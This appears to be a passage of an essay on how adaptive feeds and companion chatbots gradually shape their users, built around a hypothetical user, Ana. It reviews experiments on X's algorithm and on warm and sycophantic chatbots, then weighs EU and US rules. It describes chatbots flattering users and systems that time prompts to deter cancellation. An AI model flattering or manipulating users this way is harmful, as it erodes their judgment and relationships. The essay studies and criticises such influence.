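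Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. By itself, this result could mean that the algorithm had never affected these users, or that it had and the effects lasted after it was switched off.

Gauthier and colleagues favour the second explanation because users became more likely to follow conservative political activists after the researchers switched the algorithm on for them. The researchers worked out that these users' chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps seeing the accounts it led her to follow, rather than getting her old feed back.

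This mechanism is plausible, but nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The result for switching off comes from different people, who were already using the algorithm when the study began. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed might have reacted differently, for example because they cared more about controlling what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues got much the same result after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they say they can't rule out unrecorded ones. It is reasonable to infer that the effects persist, but no one has yet observed this directly in this experiment.

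The inference also affects how we should read older experiments. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first looked, because removing an influence from people who have long been exposed to it mainly tests whether its effects wear off. If some smokers stopped for a few weeks and their lungs stayed the same, that wouldn't show that smoking is harmless. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised, which fits the explanation, since leaving also removes the accounts they followed.

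Surveys of individuals can also miss changes in how groups of people interact. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analysed a whole online debate and found that a chronological feed consistently made it less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. Benn and Lazar's structural criticism would lead us to look for this sort of result. The paper also found that a chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the months and lowered it in the others, so the outcome of a seven-week trial may depend on when it runs.

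### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

The feed experiments mostly measured people before and after, so they can't show whether an effect was still growing. Trials with chatbots have asked people the same questions every week. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model by directly adjusting its internal activity. These ranged from a cold version that was formal and impersonal to a warm one that joked, simulated emotions and talked about supposed experiences of its own. They also decided at random whether people discussed their feelings or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

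After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the warm versions less engaging. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. People never found the warm versions more helpful. Developers usually train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate how much people will like warmth in the long run.

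Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. People with the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose in all groups, but it rose faster in theirs. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect participants knowing they were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, they came to feel less understood by it.

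A moderately warm version of the AI was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off somewhat. By the researchers' measure, typical commercial models released in 2025 were slightly less warm than the moderately warm version.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. In this trial, 45% of participants came to like and want the chatbot more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more but like it less. This pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis. Still, it weakens the argument that Ana must be satisfied with her assistant because she returns to it every day.

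At the end, participants could spend a little of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. On average they were no more likely to do so with a warm version than with a cold one. The trial also found no benefit or harm to health from warmth. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, and the effect on loneliness and social connection was nearly as small. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they did about as well as a separate group who had only one conversation at the start of the month, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit and were not harmed. (The researchers did not assign people to that separate group at random.)

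Giving the chatbot memory of earlier conversations made almost no difference to most of the results, although participants clearly noticed it. This is weak evidence against the fear that a system gains great influence over people simply by remembering them. However, the memory consisted of summaries of past chats, and the chatbot did not use it to work out what would make each person return.

An earlier trial also found more attachment, but that result is much less certain. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports on 149 people who completed a five-week trial in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to discuss personal matters with Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT for at least ten minutes a day, and the other 60 to use AI as usual. Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the AI rose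 by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second.

That figure looks large partly because most people began with low scores, and going from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a rise of 100%. Still, 40% of the active group said at the end that they felt attached, and one participant reported crying while saying goodbye to ChatGPT. The margin of error for the difference runs from 2 to 64 points. Chandra and colleagues found no significant effect on symptoms of dependence, such as trouble cutting down or neglecting other things, and about 15% of each group reported at least one by the end. Attachment and dependence are worth measuring separately because people can grow fond of a chatbot without losing control over how much they use it.

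### Flattery and other people

Influence from a chatbot could also change how people feel about one another. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. The researchers gave each participant a sycophantic chatbot (which supported whatever they thought), a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers picked topics on which uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

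The sycophantic group preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal problems less strongly than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Each difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied one roughly 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

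Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others, felt as well understood by them, and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. Of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only the preference about where to seek advice changed clearly. They had listed satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no difference in emotional well-being.

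These effects did not clearly build up over time. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted. However, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The comparison with a neutral chatbot isolates the effect of flattery, but it doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied without any chatbot. It does suggest a change that Ana's company could easily miss. Even if a log showed Ana ringing her brother as often as before, she might find the calls less rewarding because he sometimes disagrees with her.

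### When people choose the influence

Evidence that influence works better for people who choose it would support the consent view. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with one or the other for five minutes, so only some got their preference. Across the two experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis, participants generally rated AI support above human support only if they had wanted the AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted it, so the difference seems to have been in how people received the replies.

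Choice therefore affected people's experience, as defenders of consent would expect, but it did not prevent their preferences from changing. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. People were asked just after the conversation, so their answers could reflect a passing impression.

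To test longer use, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned some participants to personal topics and some to non-personal ones, and let others talk about anything. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. The researchers analysed the answers of 981 participants.

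| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose an AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

People who used an AI daily but kept to non-personal topics hardly changed, so the effects seem to have depended on what people talked about. Ana, who installed a calendar that learned and later had it drafting letters to her friends, is closest to the people who could talk about anything. That group became more willing to confide in an AI, but their willingness to confide in a human did not fall significantly more than it did in the non-personal group.

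The groups in the table differed at the start by more than chance usually produces in groups of this size. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but some other difference could have contributed to the results. The trial also had no group without AI. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an earlier paper by Fang and colleagues on this trial found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent on it.

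Free choice may also lead people towards the influence critics worry about. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A defender of consent can answer that people are entitled to prefer easy company, particularly when the known harms are so small. But participants had to choose after three brief exchanges, before they could have noticed any effect on their friendships.

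### After the influence stops

There is least evidence on whether effects last after exposure ends. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on whether people intended to seek AI companionship or believed that AI systems were conscious. After a month of daily conversations, people with the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship and 5 points higher on belief in AI consciousness. But the researchers measured this at the end of the trial, so the effects may have faded afterward.

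Two experiments on feeds suggest where lasting effects might come from. X users kept following the accounts they had followed under the algorithm. In the short-video experiment by Luo and colleagues, the recommender apparently went on showing some users more celebrity videos after the bedtime campaign ended. In both cases, the system kept a record of the influence, and that record continued to shape what people saw. If this is typical, Ana might regain her interest in the council fairly easily by herself, but less easily while her assistant still uses a year of data from when she skipped the city news. Two cases are too few to be confident of that.

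*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed existing users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with artificial characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being and less contact with people. The trials found no harm of this kind. The results may differ because Character.AI's users chose how much to use it, and people who are becoming lonely may use it more. The trials avoid that problem by assigning people at random, but their volunteers talk to a chatbot for only a few minutes a day. Both results could be right if harm occurs mainly among heavy users.

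### What the measurements leave out

None of these trials lasted long enough to show much about a year like Ana's, and some had comparison groups that isolated the influence better than others.

| Trial | Share who finished | Main comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 76% | People whose feeds stayed the same | The day after |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 82% | People who kept their earlier setting | End of about seven weeks |
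| Kirk and colleagues | 90% | People with colder versions | End of four weeks |
| Chandra and colleagues | 75% | People who used AI as usual | End of five weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 84% of those with a chatbot | People with a neutral chatbot | End of three weeks |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | 55%, with 39% in the analysis | People given other topics | End of four weeks |

We can't extend these results to a year by multiplying. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X would reach about 0.9 after a year, an enormous shift, if it grew at a steady rate, but it would still be 0.12 if it all came in the first fortnight. The trials give examples of both patterns. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting was still rising in the last week, but people's views of how much the chatbot was a friend or a tool hardly changed after the first week.

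Most of the results also depend on self-reports. Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would confide in but did not observe whom they went to. A person's standards may also change. If a chatbot makes someone expect more understanding from others, she may rate her friends lower even though they treat her as before. The accounts that people followed on X are better evidence because they don't depend on self-reports.

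Participants were paid to keep using a product, so we can learn little from the trials about who would have stayed without payment, which is what a company most wants to influence. Even with payment, Shi and colleagues excluded many people from the 28-day trial for missing daily tasks or surveys, and those who remained may have enjoyed talking to ChatGPT more than those who were excluded.

It is also hard to find people whom these systems haven't already influenced. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. The comparison group in the study by Chandra and colleagues kept using AI, and their attachment seemed to rise too, though not significantly. If AI has already changed both groups, comparing them will understate its influence.

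The trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots have a limitation that matters more for Ana. The researchers fixed each chatbot's manner in advance and kept it the same for weeks, so they did not test a closed loop in which the chatbot finds out what works on each person. Small effects from a fixed manner therefore can't show whether a system that adapts would have small effects or larger ones.

X's feed does adapt, but outsiders can see only part of what it does. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so the hostile posts they added to people's feeds came from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help. This kept them independent, but their sample was smaller, and they had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. X could also have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without telling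 them.

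## What rules and designs could make continuous influence acceptable

Nobody has run the year-long trial that would show how much an assistant like Ana's changes its users. Companies are selling such assistants anyway, and legislators have begun to write rules for them. The most ambitious text so far is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November. It would replace a 2005 directive that, the Commission concedes, predates the attention economy and personalisation. It is not yet law, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it.

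### Consent that runs out

Ana agreed once, and the company has relied on that agreement ever since. Under time-limited consent, her permission would expire after perhaps three months. Unless she renewed it, the assistant would go back to following only her stated instructions, so the company would have a reason to explain what personalisation has done for her. Stanciuc reports in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the proposed Act would apply the same idea to free trials, which could no longer turn into paid plans unless the customer actively accepted.

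Asking a user to approve every adjustment should appeal to defenders of consent, but it takes attention. If an assistant makes ten small adjustments a day and the user spends five seconds approving each, that comes to about five hours a year, and she will be tapping "yes" without reading long before the year ends. A ten-minute review every three months would take forty minutes a year. She would also learn more from it, because she would see the adjustments added up.

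Europe has already tried asking people for consent constantly. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, recalls that companies turned cookie consent into "an obstacle course". People's annoyance then became an argument against privacy law. Consent that lapses unless renewed is less open to this tactic, because Ana protects herself by ignoring the request. But she would also lose the nine o'clock reminder to ring her brother, which she wants. The company could let permission continue for purposes Ana named herself, and lapse for purposes the company added, such as selling tools to her. Either way, the company would have to keep the request out of the system's feedback loop.

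### An off switch, and what it leaves behind

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. A Chinese news report, 张's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. Companies would have to let adults switch these features off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Commission's proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

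An off switch fits both the consent view and Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid. But few people change a default, as their own evidence on pension enrolment shows. The Commission considered having the features off by default for everyone but, Domínguez de Olazábal reports, rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted users to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that a company will offer the switch and then use it as a defence of whatever it does to people who leave the feature on. The draft doesn't make clear whether that defence would work.

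Patrick Grady, head of European tech at the technology think tank ITIF (2026), objects to the whole category. He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe books and television. His point about evidence has some merit, since the chatbot trials found growing attachment but no clear effect on dependence. Still, giving adults a switch for a feature needs much less justification than banning it. His point about definitions is harder to answer. If Ana watches an extra hour a night, somebody has to choose a baseline to decide whether that is excessive, and the answer varies greatly with the baseline.

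Switching off personalisation also stops only its future influence. The experiment on X's feed suggests that Ana would still have a year of choices made under that influence. She also needs a reset that would clear what the system has learned about her and list the accounts, subscriptions and reminders she has picked up since January, so that she could drop those she no longer wants.

European law already gives people some control over ranking. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Companies can offer this version in a way that makes the choice nearly useless. Meta, for example, had been returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered it to let them choose a feed without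 profiling and to preserve that choice.

Even a choice that lasts may be too crude for Ana, since a chronological feed has its own biases. She would do better with a ranking that took instructions, such as "always include something about the city". Those who think a value is a person's own only if she can revise it would support this kind of control. But it helps Ana only if she thinks to use it, and by December she has no particular wish to read about the council.

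American states have concentrated on children. In 2024 California and New York passed laws that bar platforms from giving minors feeds based on their behaviour unless a parent consents. Of all the rules here, these laws come closest to regulating the closed loop, because they apply to feeds that learn from the user but not to those that show what the user asked for. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that platforms exercise free speech when they choose posts by their own content standards, but it left open whether that covers a feed that responds only to what users do. Whether laws of this kind survive may depend on the answer. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's rules on feeds.

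### Making the influence visible

If the trouble with Ana's feed is that she has stopped noticing it, designers could make it noticeable. Susser recommends that they sometimes give up the smoothness they usually aim for and let users see how a system is influencing them, which designers call "seamful" design. Ana's assistant might interrupt her once a month to show that she used to see three reports a week about the council and now sees one. This would take her a few seconds and give her the comparison that her weekly summary leaves out. If the interruption came every day, she would soon stop noticing it too.

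Susser also wants companies to disclose what these systems are meant to do and how they do it. The weekly summary would then need a line such as "We send this on Saturday because you are less likely to open your settings then." A company that had to print that line would probably send the summary on a different day. Disclosure can therefore do some good even if Ana never reads it, because employees, journalists and competitors will read it.

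Disclosure works less well on people who have come to trust a system. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites evidence that labelling something as AI can deepen users' trust in it, and argues that a chatbot can harm people even when they know it is an AI. A closed-loop system may also have no method of influence to disclose beyond the fact that one timing worked better than another. In that case, the company can at least publish the system's objective and how users' behaviour has changed.

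A design proposal from March 2026 combines visibility with control. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, discusses AI assistants in glasses and headsets, and starts from "co-determination", the idea that a person and an AI system should settle together who controls what. It has three principles, each meant to prevent one kind of manipulation:

- Transparency prevents trickery, because the user can see the system's intentions, reasoning and uncertainty.
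- Adaptivity prevents the system from bypassing the user's reason, because its help strengthens her own judgment and fades as she improves.
- Negotiability prevents pressure, because she can always refuse, override or reverse what it does.

In one of Piumsomboon's examples, a calendar highlights a person's recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before they schedule work on a rest day. In another, an air traffic manager reviews a list of routes the AI has drafted and can reverse any clearance before it goes out. For Ana, a similar pause before purchases after 10 p.m. would deal with the tools fairly well. It would be easy to build, and she could turn it off.

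Piumsomboon claims too much in calling the principles a systematic defence against manipulation. Overriding works much less well for a report that never appeared than for a purchase or flight route the user can see. The careless influence that Klenk describes could also continue under all three principles, since a company may offer explanations and an undo button while caring only about renewals. Adaptivity is the most demanding principle because the market rewards the opposite. A subscription business loses a customer when someone no longer needs its help, though a tutor would count that as success. If Ana's assistant taught her to write difficult letters and then stopped drafting them, that would be good evidence that it served her, although she might be annoyed because she wanted the letters written.

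### Limits on what a system may pursue

Unlike the proposals so far, limits on the system itself don't require Ana to do anything. In an essay on human resilience, Rosenberg (2026) argues that conversational AI should not be allowed to form a closed loop around people to talk them into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. Even when people request such influence, it would be legal only for medical, health and educational purposes, with consent case by case. An agent would also have to tell users whenever it spoke for a sponsor, though Rosenberg would prefer to ban conversational advertising altogether.

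People who think careless influence is manipulation have good reason to support the core of this rule, because it applies to what the system is optimising, not to how any single message feels. It would clearly stop the coffeehouse couple with their new car. For Ana, the rule is too narrow because it covers only conversation, and her feed changed her more than any conversation did. It is also too broad. If she asked the assistant to get her to ring her brother more often, the rule would forbid it to learn from her reactions how to persuade her, because the purpose is neither medical nor educational. It seems better to keep the requirement that she ask and drop the list of permitted purposes.

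Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act prohibits online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. The new ban would apply to any business with an online interface, so it would cover Ana's assistant. An annex lists ten practices that are always unfair, including, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, repeatedly trying to get people to reverse a decision. That comes close to banning hypernudges that follow people. Offering Ana the chisels she has already turned down might break the rule, unless the company can argue that a new message at a new moment is a new offer.

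The proposal also treats time as something a business can take unfairly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", like a purchase. A company could break the law by distorting Ana's decision to keep watching, even if she spent no money. The Commission also considers lost time in its estimates. As 张 reports them, the rules would prevent €13.7 billion of losses a year if lost time is included, and cost businesses €678 million a year.

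The draft protects people less well when their vulnerability is temporary. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, and not just age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But the circumstance has to be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and being tired late at night is unlikely to qualify. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the draft's article on advertising contains no such ban and covers only minors and sensitive personal data.

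### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

One European ban on manipulation by AI is already in force. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI outright. To show a breach of paragraph 1(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially.
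3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Before the Act passed, lawyers and ethicists argued over the word "subliminal". In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that affects people who don't know they have perceived it. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that keeps a lorry driver at the wheel for too long. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), which Huawei funded, argued that this meaning would make the ban nearly pointless. Such stimuli have weak effects that rarely last beyond a tenth of a second, and they play no part in the influence that worries people, such as targeted advertising and recommender systems. But industry feared that a loose definition would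 cover almost everything.

Bermúdez and colleagues proposed calling a technique subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Their definition would include messages that a company developed through repeated testing and personalisation. It would also cover nearly everything Ana's assistant does, including the nine o'clock reminder. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that companies may use as many subliminal techniques as they like if the techniques don't distort behaviour in harmful ways. Parliament and the member states later added the words about manipulative and deceptive techniques, so less now depends on how "subliminal" is defined.

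The word "purposefully" raises the problem of the missing manipulator again, since nobody chose Saturday. Krook suggests an answer based on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king. The hunter intends the king's death indirectly. Designers who aim for retention and can see how their system affects people may intend those effects in the same way. The Act also covers distortion that is only an effect, so the company can't defend itself just by saying that it had another goal.

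The element about decisions is harder to apply to continuous influence. Although it suits a purchase, it fits Ana's loss of interest in the council poorly, because she never decided to stop reading about it. A regulator could treat skipping the reports each evening as a decision, but would then have to show that the system impaired her ability to make it.

The Act comes closest to recognising accumulation in its harm element. Krook notes that the explanatory recital includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Recitals don't bind courts, but judges use them to interpret laws. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission also tells authorities to consider cumulative effects, how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Krook still doubts that the Act will prevent much harm from long relationships with chatbots, because significant harm is hard to prove when a system has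 reinforced someone's low mood through months of conversations that each seem insignificant.

Paragraph 1(b) is simpler because it doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The table applies both paragraphs to two of Ana's cases and to a chatbot that deepens a depressed fourteen-year-old's misery over several months.

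| Element | Late-evening tools | Fading city news | The fourteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Perhaps, if the timing exploits tiredness | Probably not | Exploiting her age is enough under 1(b) |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if she would refuse at noon | Doubtful, though her reading changed | Yes, if she withdraws or harms herself as a result |
| Impaired decision | Possibly, for each purchase | No clear decision to examine | Not needed under 1(b) |
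| Significant harm | Probably too little money | Very hard to show | Yes |

A regulator can therefore add up the harm over a year, but under 1(a) must still connect it to decisions that the system impaired. That requirement suits a series of small tricks better than a gradual change in what someone cares about, which it does not fit. A ban with fines in the millions probably shouldn't cover every such change.

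### A duty of care and someone to enforce it

Susser's remaining proposal is to hold the makers of adaptive systems to the highest standard of care, allowing them to build only systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests". Susser draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin, who held that when one party's interests are vulnerable to a second party's choices, the second has a special responsibility to protect them. Parents, guardians and trustees have such duties. Susser adds that designers have strong incentives to neglect users' interests and can expect nobody to notice, like the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible.

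No recommender system could meet Susser's standard as worded, because there will always be some doubt about whether furniture serves Ana better than local politics. A duty of loyalty would be easier to apply. It would require the company to put Ana's interests first when they conflict with its own, which the company could do without a theory of the good life. The company could show her chairs because she likes chairs, but it could not send the summary on Saturday to stop her from cancelling.

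American courts have begun to impose something like a duty of care after harm has occurred. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman, K.G.M., and awarded $6 million. 张 reports testimony that as a teenager she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. She challenged the design of the services rather than particular posts, so the court could consider the effect of years of use without having to identify one decisive video. But a lawsuit requires someone who has already suffered serious harm, so Ana, who is only a little short of sleep and likes her workshop, could never bring one.

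Regulators can act earlier. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their design every year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. In February 2026, according to 张, the Commission preliminarily found that a short-video platform's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations were unlawfully addictive under the Act. People who object to unaccountable power should support this sort of oversight most, because it doesn't depend on what any one user notices or accepts.

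Audits would work better with a baseline. A regulator could require the company to run a permanent randomised trial in which the assistant acts only on instructions for a small group of users, and to report the results every year. Auditors would still depend on the company to run the trial honestly, and an assistant with fewer than 45 million European users might not be covered by the present rules.

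### Where the safeguards get in each other's way

Ana's company could adopt all of these proposals and leave her worse off. She would get a request to renew her consent, a monthly interruption, a pause before evening purchases, an explanation beside each suggestion and a page of ranking controls. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they would take more patience than she has. After a few weeks she would dismiss them all, and the company would still have a record of her agreeing to everything.

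The company should therefore ask her questions only when her answer could change something that matters to her, such as when it installs a new model or starts taking a commission on her purchases. Other protections can come from rules that need no attention from her, such as a ban on using her reactions to discourage her from cancelling.

The reset conflicts with oversight. If Ana deletes a year of data, she also deletes the evidence of what the system did to her, which an auditor or a court might need. A third party could keep a sealed copy of the system's decisions that the company could not use for ranking, but Ana would then have to accept that a record of her year still exists.

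Caring for a user can also conflict with leaving her in control. In the summer, Ana turns off the evening pause because she is tired of it. A company with a duty of loyalty should let her, unless its own system has been choosing the moments when the pause irritates her most. If she had instead asked in January for a pause that she couldn't turn off until morning, as the smoker asked the friend to keep the cigarettes, the company should refuse to turn it off that evening but let her cancel it the next day.
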